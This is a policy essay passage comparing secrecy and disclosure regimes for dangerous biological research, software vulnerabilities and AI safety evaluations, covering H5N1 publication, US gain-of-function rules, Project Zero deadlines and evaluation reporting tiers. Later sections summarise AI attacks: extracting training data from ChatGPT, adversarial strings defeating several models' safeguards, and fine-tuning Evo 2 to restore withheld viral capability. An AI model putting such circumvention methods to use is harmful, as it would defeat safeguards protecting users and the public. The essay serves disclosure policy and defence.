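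Reviewers who find such a paper could change its content, delay it or limit who receives it. The board suggested, for instance, waiting until defences were widely available. But it thought that reviewing a finished manuscript was far too late, and wanted institutions to look for dangers while researchers are planning a project and can still choose a safer way to answer the same question.

### A licence to publish

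Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, so the American decision didn't settle whether he could publish. The Dutch government treated sending his manuscript to an American journal as an export. European Union rules required a licence to export certain pathogens, including H5N1, and the technology for producing them. Fouchier applied under protest in April 2012, the government granted the licence that month, and *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway to establish that he had not needed a licence.

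The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied to Fouchier's study. The rules define basic research as work that isn't primarily directed at a specific practical aim, and the court found that the study had such an aim. Practical value to health officials had been the best argument for publishing the paper in the United States, but in the Netherlands a practical aim meant that the author needed a licence.

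An appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in 2015 because the medical centre already had its licence and so had nothing to gain from the case. The court did not decide whether scientists need a licence to publish such research.

Export licensing also involves checking a list and then making a judgement, but it gives the government much more power than the NSABB had. The journals could have ignored the board's advice, whereas a scientist who publishes without a required licence may be breaking the law. A licensing officer can also refuse a licence without persuading 18 experts or explaining a split vote to the public.

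### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013 two scientists at the California Department of Public Health, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick infant. They believed that existing antitoxins would not work well against it. With the journal's agreement, they withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until there was an effective treatment. This embargo was tied to an event, so it seemed to fit the board's third feature.

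Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later tested the toxin. In 2015 Maslanka and colleagues reported in the same journal that an antitoxin already in use did neutralise it, so the main reason for withholding the sequence had been mistaken.

The belief that no treatment worked was both the reason for the secrecy and the claim that most needed checking. Other laboratories could not study the toxin properly without the sequence or a sample, so withholding them made the mistake harder to find. It is uncertain how much this delayed the correction, because testing would have taken a while anyway. If the first report had been right, publishing the sequence immediately could have done great harm, and nobody could have reversed it. A temporary restriction was reasonable given what Barash and Arnon knew, but it would have been better to send the material quickly to several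 trusted laboratories with instructions to try to disprove the claim.

### From listed agents to banned outcomes

After the H5N1 dispute, American policy changed repeatedly. The main changes were in what brought a project into review and who then judged it.

| Year | What brought work into review | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents and seven kinds of experiment | Federal funding agencies |
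| 2014 | The same lists | Research institutions, working with the agencies |
| 2017 | Research expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen | A panel at the federal health department, before it funded the work |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents and nine outcomes, plus work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Institutions and agencies, with further review for pandemic pathogens |
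| 2026 | Any biological agent, if the work could lead to one of seven outcomes and serious consequences | The researcher, the institution and a single federal review body |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety practitioners' views of the policy, write that the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means research that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or transmissible, could have significant consequences for society, and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. The outcomes resemble those in earlier policies, according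 to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of agents. The seven outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. The government will not fund research that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could have significant negative consequences for society. It may still fund research that only might lead there, after a review:

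1. The lead researcher decides whether the project could meet the definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it could, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they also write a plan that changes the experiments to avoid the banned outcomes.
3. A single federal review body examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
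4. The funding agency decides.

The policy combines a categorical ban with case-by-case review, but it changes the order of the 2012 policy, which began with a simple list and left the difficult judgement until afterwards. Researchers must now make difficult judgements from the start about whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood" and whether its consequences would be serious enough. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, praises the policy for replacing several "complex and subjective" ones with a single clear standard. This praise is hard to accept, since the new policy keeps most of the subjectivity.

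Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. There is already some evidence that the suspension was too strict. Huxiu reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies. The suspension was a stopgap, so the permanent rules might work better, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency set its own requirements. The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance.

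Penalties may also push researchers towards caution. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned research can lose their current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, but nobody is penalised for wrongly abandoning a useful experiment. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is harmless. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government answers that the policy doesn't prohibit essential medical products, and a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the benefits of research that contributes to them.

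The new rules concern publication only indirectly. A researcher's plan may include warning journals before submitting a manuscript, and editors "could consider" a stricter review, but no official has to approve a paper. The rules are mainly meant to keep researchers from producing dangerous results. The H5N1 experiments would probably be ineligible for federal money today, and so would the reconstruction of the 1918 virus, which the NSABB judged fit to publish in full. Early review follows the board's advice to act early and avoids having to keep finished results secret. But early reviewers know less about what an experiment will find. Stopping an experiment also leaves no results for anyone to request, while readers of a redacted paper can press for the missing details.

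### Who can check the reviewers

Secrecy about laboratories has a separate legal basis. A 2002 law on bioterrorism requires laboratories to register with the government before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The law bars the responsible federal agencies from releasing records under FOIA that would identify which laboratory has which agent or describe a laboratory's security measures. It is one of the statutes that Exemption 3 incorporates. Inspection reports are subject to a harm test, under which an agency may withhold the identifying parts only if it determines that releasing them would endanger public health or safety.

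*USA Today* encountered this secrecy in 2015, when its reporters investigated accidents at high-security biological laboratories. They identified more than 200 such laboratories and found hundreds of accidents and safety violations. Federal officials would not name the laboratories that had faced enforcement action over select agents. The reporters got much of their material from the institutions, some of it through state public-records laws. The federal statute does not override those laws in the same way.

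Publishing a laboratory's name and the agents it holds could help a thief. But neighbours and the legislators who fund the work need the name to find out whether a particular laboratory keeps making mistakes. Since 2016 the select-agent programme has published yearly totals of losses and releases, which show whether accidents are becoming more common overall but not where they happen. For research with genetically modified organisms, institutions must report significant accidents to NIH, and anyone can request the reports under FOIA (NIH, 2026). An accident with a modified select agent could therefore produce one report that the public can request and another whose identifying details are secret.

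Case-by-case review can be even harder to check, as the health department's review panel shows. Under its 2017 rules, the panel considered whether the department should fund research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. It approved two flu projects, one involving Fouchier and one led by Kawaoka. The public learned of the approvals only when *Science* reported them in February 2019. Later that month, Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, complained in the *Washington Post* that the department had disclosed neither the panel's reasoning nor its members. The department had told *Science* that the reviews contained proprietary information and details of competing grant applications.

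That may have justified redacting the reviews, but hardly withholding all of them. In 2012 the NSABB had published its votes and the reasons of both the majority and the dissenters without giving away the experiments, and its later report named its members. Anyone can read the select-agent statute and see what sort of information the government withholds. Outsiders could also read the panel's general criteria, but they couldn't tell whether the reviewers had applied them sensibly or had a personal stake in the decision.

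Informal review can stay hidden even longer. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how NIH scientists discussed a coronavirus research proposal in 2016. Citing the emails, the campaign group argues that the scientists relied on assumptions instead of checking further. Whether or not that is fair, outsiders could not examine the committee's reasoning until the emails came out years later.

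President Trump's 2025 order called for a public source of information on individual research programmes and awards, including those that officials had stopped. The 2026 policy provides for less public information. The new review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise security, confidential business information or intellectual property. It must also provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy doesn't specify that the names will be public. When institutions tell agencies about dangerous research funded from other sources, the agencies will treat the information as proprietary where appropriate. The annual report could still improve on the 2017 panel if it includes reasons for each recommendation, rather than just a count of approvals and refusals.

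### Biological data for training AI

Some developers of AI models for biology already withhold data from them. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms when it trained Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025. This categorical exclusion is easy to apply because databases already sort viruses by host, but it also removes many harmless viruses. It works only while users can't train the model on the excluded data themselves. Black and colleagues reported later in 2025 that further training on viral sequences restored some of the missing ability.

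In February 2026 a group of researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins proposed a more selective system in *Science*. Their five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels, classify data by how much it would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. Most biological data would stay open. The higher levels would have tighter access controls and cover data such as measurements linking a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads. Researchers have suggested similar tiers for reporting the results of AI biology tests.

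Sorting data by what a model could learn from it matches the danger better than sorting by organism, but it takes more judgement. Someone has to predict what a future model could learn from a dataset, perhaps in combination with others, and the answer may change as models improve. The proposal would also need a trusted way to give restricted information to scientists in many countries, which the government failed to build in 2012. One advantage over the H5N1 case is that researchers can assign a level to a dataset before they collect it.

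The July 2026 policy sets no such levels. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution of concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make or modify the agent. The White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI for biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported.

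## Time limits on secrecy in software vulnerability disclosure

The Californian scientists who withheld the botulinum sequence made its release depend on a treatment and set no deadline, whereas people who find software flaws usually set one. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder privately reports a flaw to whoever can repair it, usually the software vendor, and keeps the details from almost everyone else for a limited time. This period of withholding, which ends on a set date or event, is called an embargo. If the vendor has not fixed the flaw by the deadline, the finder normally publishes the details anyway.

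### One flaw in a graphics processor

On 27 February 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported a flaw to the British company Imagination. The flaw concerned PowerVR, a line of graphics processors that Imagination designs and other companies build into their chips. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public table, lists the main dates. The disclosure rules come from a Project Zero policy last updated in 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2019).

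1. Project Zero sent Imagination a detailed technical description and gave it 90 days, until 28 May. Almost nobody outside the team and the company could read the report.
2. Within about a week, under a trial that began in 2025, the team was due to announce that it had reported a flaw in PowerVR, without saying what the flaw was.
3. Imagination fixed the flaw on 8 June, 101 days after the report. The policy allows up to 14 extra days if a vendor commits to finishing within them, which would cover this delay.
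4. Users then get some time to install a fix before the details come out. This is normally 30 days, but a vendor that needs the extra fortnight can't push publication past day 120, which here was 27 June.

Imagination's fix did not immediately protect phones, because chip and device makers still had to build it into their own updates. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". In early November, the table listed 57 flaws reported in 2026 as resolved. For 46 of them, including the flaw Imagination fixed, there was no known date on which any user's device was protected.

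### A default, some exceptions and an end date

Other organisations use different deadlines. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports between finders and vendors, adopted a 45-day deadline in October 2000 (CERT/CC 2000). The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security company, allows 120 days but no extensions.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | VulnCheck |
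|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45 days | 90 days, or 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline | 120 days |
| Reasons to publish sooner | Attackers are using the flaw, or it is especially serious | 7-day deadline if attackers are using the flaw | 7-day deadline if attackers are using the flaw |
| Reasons to publish later | The repair requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system | A fix is due within 14 days; very rarely, other reasons | None |

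All three begin with a categorical rule that keeps a newly reported flaw secret for a default period, without anyone having to show that publishing it would do harm. Judgement about the particular flaw mostly changes when the secrecy ends. Anyone who wants to extend it has to ask before the deadline. Under freedom-of-information law, by contrast, the person who wants disclosure has to request the record and perhaps sue.

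Disclosure policies vary in how much judgement they allow. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets the centre negotiate dates with vendors or decline to publish a flaw. Project Zero had made only 10 exceptions to its deadline in 2,103 cases by July 2025. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors, which stayed secret for 216 days. Vendors seem to take the deadline seriously. Of 1,927 flaws reported since a 14-day extension became available in 2015, they fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. The other 60 became public without a fix.

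The two organisations also disagree about who should be told before publication. CERT/CC generally tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, and may warn at-risk operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero refuses requests for early access by default, because it has seen wider sharing cause leaks, slow down patches and lead to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Tiered disclosure for AI could have the same problems, although Project Zero's policy also excludes some people who could use the information to protect themselves.

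When CERT/CC introduced its deadline, the security trainer Alan Paller objected in Government Technology that even 45 days of silence was too long because "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he admitted that CERT/CC would be criticised whatever it did. Publishing an unfixed flaw is also risky, but Project Zero argues that publishing a small number of them makes little difference to attackers. Its reports usually describe only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw. The team also expects a patch to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

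The 2026 table gives some reason to doubt that last point. On 3 November it listed six unfixed flaws that were past their deadlines, two of them by 141 days. Five of the six were in Google's Android and Pixel products. The public deadlines still make Google more accountable, since anyone can see that it is late in fixing flaws its own researchers found.

### Announcing that a secret exists

The table comes from the 2025 trial, under which Project Zero now names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis hoped that companies further down the supply chain would learn that a fix was coming and press for it. He expected the announcement not to help attackers because it contains no technical details and complex software always has flaws anyway. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*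 (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

The announcements are like a Vaughn index, since outsiders can see from them what someone is withholding without seeing its contents. But US agencies generally produce an index only after a requester sues, while Project Zero publishes its list within days. A similar list would suit AI safeguards well. It could show that a researcher had reported a jailbreak to a developer in March and that the developer hadn't fixed it by June, without revealing the prompt.

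Willis's claim about attackers may be weaker now than when he made it. Knowing that a product contains a flaw helps an attacker little if finding the flaw takes an expert months, but it helps more if AI agents can search the product cheaply. On 25 August 2026 Project Zero reported 14 flaws in Apple's image codecs, the code that reads and writes picture files, and an attacker who saw the list would know to search there.

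### How long the deadline should be

A shorter deadline makes vendors hurry but exposes users if the patch is late. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this as a problem for a planner, such as CERT/CC, who sets the deadline, and a vendor who then decides when to release a patch. A simplified version needs five quantities:

- *T* is the protected period, the time before the planner publishes the flaw.
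- *τ* is the time the vendor takes to release a patch.
- *C*(*τ*) is the vendor's cost of making the patch, which falls if it takes longer.
- *L*(*τ*, *T*) is users' losses from attacks. They rise if the patch comes later, and for any given patch date they fall if the secrecy lasts longer.
- *λ* is the share of those losses that the vendor bears, for instance through lost customers. It is less than 1.

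The vendor chooses *τ* to minimise *C*(*τ*) + *λL*(*τ*, *T*), but the cost to society is *C*(*τ*) + *L*(*τ*, *T*). Because the vendor ignores part of its users' losses, it patches too slowly. The planner can't choose *τ* directly, but a smaller *T* makes each further day without a patch more costly to the vendor. If it is best to publish before the patch is ready, the best *T* satisfies

−∂*L*/∂*T* = (1 − *λ*) × ∂*L*/∂*τ* × d*τ*/d*T*

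The left side is the direct harm to users from ending secrecy a day earlier. The right side is the benefit of the resulting faster patch, counting only the losses the vendor would otherwise ignore. If the vendor bore all the losses, *λ* would be 1 and the right side would be zero, so there would be no reason to publish before the patch. The right side is also zero if the vendor can't work any faster, because then d*τ*/d*T* is zero.

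Arora and colleagues concluded that the planner should shorten the protected period to speed up the vendor, and that the patch and the disclosure will sometimes coincide. They also found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature, the planner should publish earlier. But this can raise the total cost, because earlier publication harms the users who can't protect themselves.

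Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that disclosure speeds up patches. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, they used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to estimate how likely a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was to do so at any given moment. Disclosure raised that likelihood nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws and to flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

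This is fairly good evidence that publicity speeds up vendors, though flaws published early may differ from those kept secret in ways the records don't capture. It doesn't show that users are safer, which also depends on how many attacks happen before the patch. Project Zero's experience also suggests that publicity speeds up vendors. Before it set deadlines, many fixes took more than six months, and one vendor's response later became 40% faster over seven years.

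### Flaws the US government keeps

When the US government finds a software flaw, or learns of one from a contractor, and wants to use it for hacking, officials decide whether to tell the vendor under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). They decide case by case, and the secrecy has no final deadline. The journalist Kim Zetter describes the procedure in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. An agency submits the flaw with a recommendation, and other agencies have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they can't agree, a board votes. The agency has seven business days to carry out a decision to disclose, and the board reviews any decision to withhold every year.

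Under the government's 2017 charter for the process, officials consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether the vendor would produce a patch that users would install. They weigh these defensive concerns against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. They also consider the effects on relations with companies and foreign partners. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

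These are sensible questions, but outsiders can learn very little about the answers. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were ones it had considered in earlier years. The government doesn't know how many of the 39 were patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

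The government had earlier said it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed. If that rate applied to the new submissions in 2023, officials kept at most three of them. Nobody outside the government can check this, because the appendix gives no total for flaws reviewed or kept. It also omits how long the government withheld the 10 older flaws and why it then disclosed them. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained that the public can't tell how often agencies with an interest in hacking outvote those responsible for defence. Some flaws never reach the board, including those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement.

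The government's past conduct justifies some suspicion. Officials first revealed the process in 2014, to rebut a report that the National Security Agency had known about the Heartbleed flaw and kept it secret. But Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that agencies had not properly followed the process between 2010 and 2013. Congress has written only the reporting requirements into law, so a president can change the rest of the process.

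Much of the case for keeping a flaw secret depends on whether someone else will find it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of about 200 unpatched flaws. They estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of such a collection in a year and that flaws lasted almost seven years on average. These figures make secrecy look fairly safe for any one flaw, but they date from before AI made it easy to search for flaws. If many people now run similar models on the same code, they will probably find the same flaws much more often.

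### Reporting to European authorities

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software, sets deadlines for reporting flaws that attackers are already using. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer must report such a flaw within 24 hours, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). A fuller notification must follow within 72 hours. The report goes through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team, which normally forwards it to teams in the other countries where the product is sold.

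The platform will hold details of some of Europe's most dangerous unrepaired flaws, so it is an obvious target. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (European Commission, 2026) therefore lets the team that first receives a notification delay passing on all or part of it on certain grounds.

| Ground for delay | When the delay must or may end |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects a fix or protective advice within 72 hours | After 72 hours if none has appeared |
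| The notification itself would be enough for someone to build an attack | When a fix or protective advice is available |
| A partial notification gives the other teams enough to protect people | The same; the full notification then follows |
| The team is mediating a coordinated disclosure | When delay is no longer strictly necessary and those involved consent |
| Another team can't keep the information secure | When that team has dealt with the problem |
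| Someone has compromised the reporting platform | When ENISA confirms that the platform is secure again |

For the first four grounds, the team must also conclude that the risks of sharing outweigh the security benefits, and that restricting who may handle the information would not be enough. It must immediately tell ENISA why it is delaying and when it intends to share. This exemption is better designed than most in freedom-of-information law because it combines a list of grounds, a judgement of harm, partial release, a second body that sees the reasons, and a condition for ending the delay.

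If a team delays sharing a notification because it would enable an attack, that ground for delay ends only when there is a fix or protective advice. If the manufacturer never produces either, the regulation sets no final date, and teams in other countries could remain unaware of a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The regulation limits every delay to what is "strictly necessary", but the team that chose secrecy also decides what is necessary. These rules cover sharing among authorities, so none of the end conditions requires anyone to tell the public.

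### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

All of these deadlines assume that vendors can keep up with the reports. At a July 2026 forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of software flaws, heard concerns about the growing volume of reports. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but only 126 had led to entries in that catalogue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

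That is about one entry for every 183 findings. Some findings were presumably minor, mistaken or too recent to publish, so the ratio doesn't show how many flaws remain unfixed. But if even a tenth of the findings are real and serious, maintainers have more than 2,000 flaws to repair, probably too many for deadlines to work in the usual way.

Project Zero could defend publishing unfixed flaws because there were only a handful. Publishing thousands would give attackers far more to choose from, including some that are easy to exploit. Extending every deadline would avoid this, but the embargo would no longer have a reliable end, and maintainers would have less reason to hurry.

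In the model of Arora and colleagues, AI has opposing effects on the best deadline. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who can't work much faster, so a shorter deadline speeds up patches only slightly and leaves users more exposed. However, if attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, secrecy protects users less, and ending it early does less harm. Which effect is larger probably depends on the software. A rich vendor with widely attacked products should get a short deadline, while a volunteer may need more time or, better, a tested patch along with the report.

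So far, there is little evidence that attackers exploit AI-found flaws unusually often. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%) by the end of June 2026, about the same rate as for other flaws. The Next Web reported that the report's author called AI discovery "overhyped" relative to the evidence. But the count is weak evidence of what would happen if thousands of unfixed flaws became public at once.

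### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether AI researchers should borrow their publication norms from computer security. They argued that the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, how well attackers and defenders can use it, how much effort goes into finding a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread. These factors often favour publishing software flaws. They thought nobody could assume the same for AI research, particularly where defenders would have to change society instead of a program.

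The comparison works best for a flaw in a model that runs on its developer's own servers. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it would eventually produce pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI could change the service for every user at once, so there was no delay between releasing a fix and users receiving it. But the researchers warned that blocking this one attack would not remove the memorised data, which another prompt might still extract. Likewise, when an embargo on a jailbreak ends, the developer may have blocked only the original wording.

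One flaw can also affect many companies' models. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that strings of text they had generated using open models could defeat the safeguards of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. A flaw in a single model can also affect the products built on it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, described a jailbreak that took experts six hours to develop and estimated that such a finding could affect hundreds of millions of downstream users. It argued that existing deadlines and severity scores were not designed for such findings.

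Shayne Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a shared centre to pass reports to everyone affected. The centre would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. The case for it is strong when a flaw affects several companies' models, because a researcher might not know whom to warn. Project Zero's experience of leaks suggests that the centre should send a working prompt only to developers who can act on it, and give everyone else a description.

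A dangerous capability is harder to fit into this system, because it may come from useful knowledge rather than a mistake. A model that can explain virology to a student may be able to explain it to a terrorist. The developer can add filters but often can't remove the ability without losing something valuable. The real defence might be a vaccine or better screening of DNA orders, and a 90-day deadline puts little pressure on the people who would provide them.

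A developer that has released a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own machines, can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have. Anyone who wants to misuse the old version has no reason to update. Publishing a way around the model's safeguards will therefore never become safe, whereas publishing a phone vulnerability does once most people have installed the patch. Companies that built products on the model still need a warning so that they can add their own protections.

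For hazards like these, a review date would make more sense than a publication date. The public could learn immediately that a problem exists, and the people who can reduce the danger could get the details. On the review date, whoever wanted to keep the rest secret would have to explain what harm publishing it could still do. The VEP has annual reviews of this kind, but no public list of what the government is withholding.

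## What AI developers and evaluators leave out of their published evaluations

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have no convention as settled as the 90-day disclosure deadline for software flaws, and they mostly decide for themselves what to publish. Several groups have proposed shared rules. The most detailed proposals cover biology, where a careless report might help someone make a weapon.

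### The industry's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from a biological safety test into tiers by who should see it. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An asterisk marks information that might belong in a different tier depending on the results.

| Tier | Audience | Information | Reason |
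|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, general method, methods and results for public tests, who took part, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations | Readers can judge the study, at little risk |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full accounts of how an attack might happen\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation\*, techniques for getting more out of the model\* | Experts can improve the work, but the details might guide attackers |
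| 3 | Those who can reduce the risk, such as the model's developer | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data, private datasets | Sharing is too risky even among trusted experts |

The Forum wants to avoid both information hazards, meaning content that would itself help an attacker, and attention hazards, which arise when a report merely gets people thinking about a way to misuse AI. Attention hazards are probably real, but almost any biology result could create one, so a claim that a report would do so is as hard to disprove as the mosaic argument.

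An evaluator should share something more widely only with "high confidence" that doing so will create neither hazard. If nobody can tell whether a test question is dangerous, it stays secret under this rule, whereas the American foreseeable-harm test would, at least on paper, require its release.

The Forum's system is categorical but leaves a lot of discretion, because only ten of the 18 kinds of information have a fixed tier and the other eight carry an asterisk. Those eight include some of what outsiders most want to know, such as the main findings and which models the evaluator tested. The advice on naming models is also inconsistent. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help, but elsewhere advises against naming a model if the results reveal a vulnerability that could greatly increase biological risk. An evaluator who found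 such a vulnerability in a public model could justify either choice.

Some experts want evaluators to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the evidence to check the claim and the results contain less that could help an attacker. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the evaluator might publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a sensible way to limit hazards, but the public then learns least about the most dangerous models. A company that suddenly published less might also reveal the result it was trying to hide.

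The Frontier Model Forum called the tiers preliminary and planned to refine them. In September 2026, its *Publications* list included no later version.

### Two approaches that rely more on judgement

ISED, the Canadian department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators to publish as much as they can but to consider withholding three kinds of material: datasets with dangerous content, findings about how to attack a model, and test questions that developers might later use for training. It says every report should at least explain the test's purpose and method, identify the model and its settings, describe the uncertainty in the results, and disclose any conflict of interest.

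These lists are fixed, but the evaluator must judge how much detail is too much. Under the Canadian advice, she should withhold from the public every feature of the method that "could assist malicious actors", a much lower bar for withholding than the one Judge Millett set for the FBI. The advice also doesn't provide for anyone to review her decision.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University fixes the procedure and leaves the decision open. His disclosure ladder has four levels: publish the material, publish it with redactions, share it only with vetted outsiders, or announce the restriction now and release the material later. A committee chooses the level. It includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert, and it must answer five questions in writing:

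1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible and how serious is the harm?
3. Could redaction or controlled access reduce it?
4. Which level of the ladder applies?
5. When, or on what condition, will the committee reconsider?

If an answer is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. When it approves a restriction, it publishes a log entry giving the level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the members' names. Critics can appeal to a new committee where at least half the members took no part in the first decision.

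This amounts to a harm test with a public index and a review date. It is a better design than the Forum's for anyone worried about overbroad secrecy, but it is a lot of work for a company that releases models often. Navaie lets a company's own safety team replace the outside expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named external reviewer.

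### One biology evaluation, sorted twice

A real evaluation shows where the tiers and a harm test differ. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 with a system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks that test whether it can plan every step of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On separate virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Several of the biology scores came from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was.

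The complete file of an evaluation includes the prompts and the settings of the filters that block dangerous requests. An evaluator applying a harm test to that file would ask, for each item, whether releasing it would probably give an attacker significant help beyond what is already public.

| Item | Under the Forum's tiers | Under a harm test |
|---|---|---|
| Headline scores | Public, unless the result is too sensitive | Publish, since Anthropic already says it treats the model as able to help with known weapons |
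| Task descriptions | Public in outline, with detailed methods for trusted networks | Publish the outline and any harmless details, but withhold a breakdown that would work as a plan |
| Prompts | Public examples if harmless or redacted; the private set stays in Tier 3 | Read each prompt and publish the harmless ones |
| Expert baselines | Public | Publish |
| Safeguard settings | No clear place | Publish whether the safeguards were on, but withhold the exact settings |

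The two methods give the same result for the scores and baselines. They differ most on the prompts, because the tiers keep private datasets secret as a class, including any questions about routine laboratory work. Under a harm test, the evaluator would publish those questions unless she withheld them to keep the evaluation valid, as the Canadian advice allows. She would then have to give that reason, so readers would know that the questions weren't dangerous.

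Safeguard settings don't fit the Forum's list well. The nearest entries are techniques for getting more out of a model (Tier 2) and specific vulnerabilities (Tier 3). Readers need to know when safeguards were off, because the scores then measure what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. An attacker would gain much more from knowing the exact threshold at which a filter blocks a request, because they could adjust a prompt to stay just below it.

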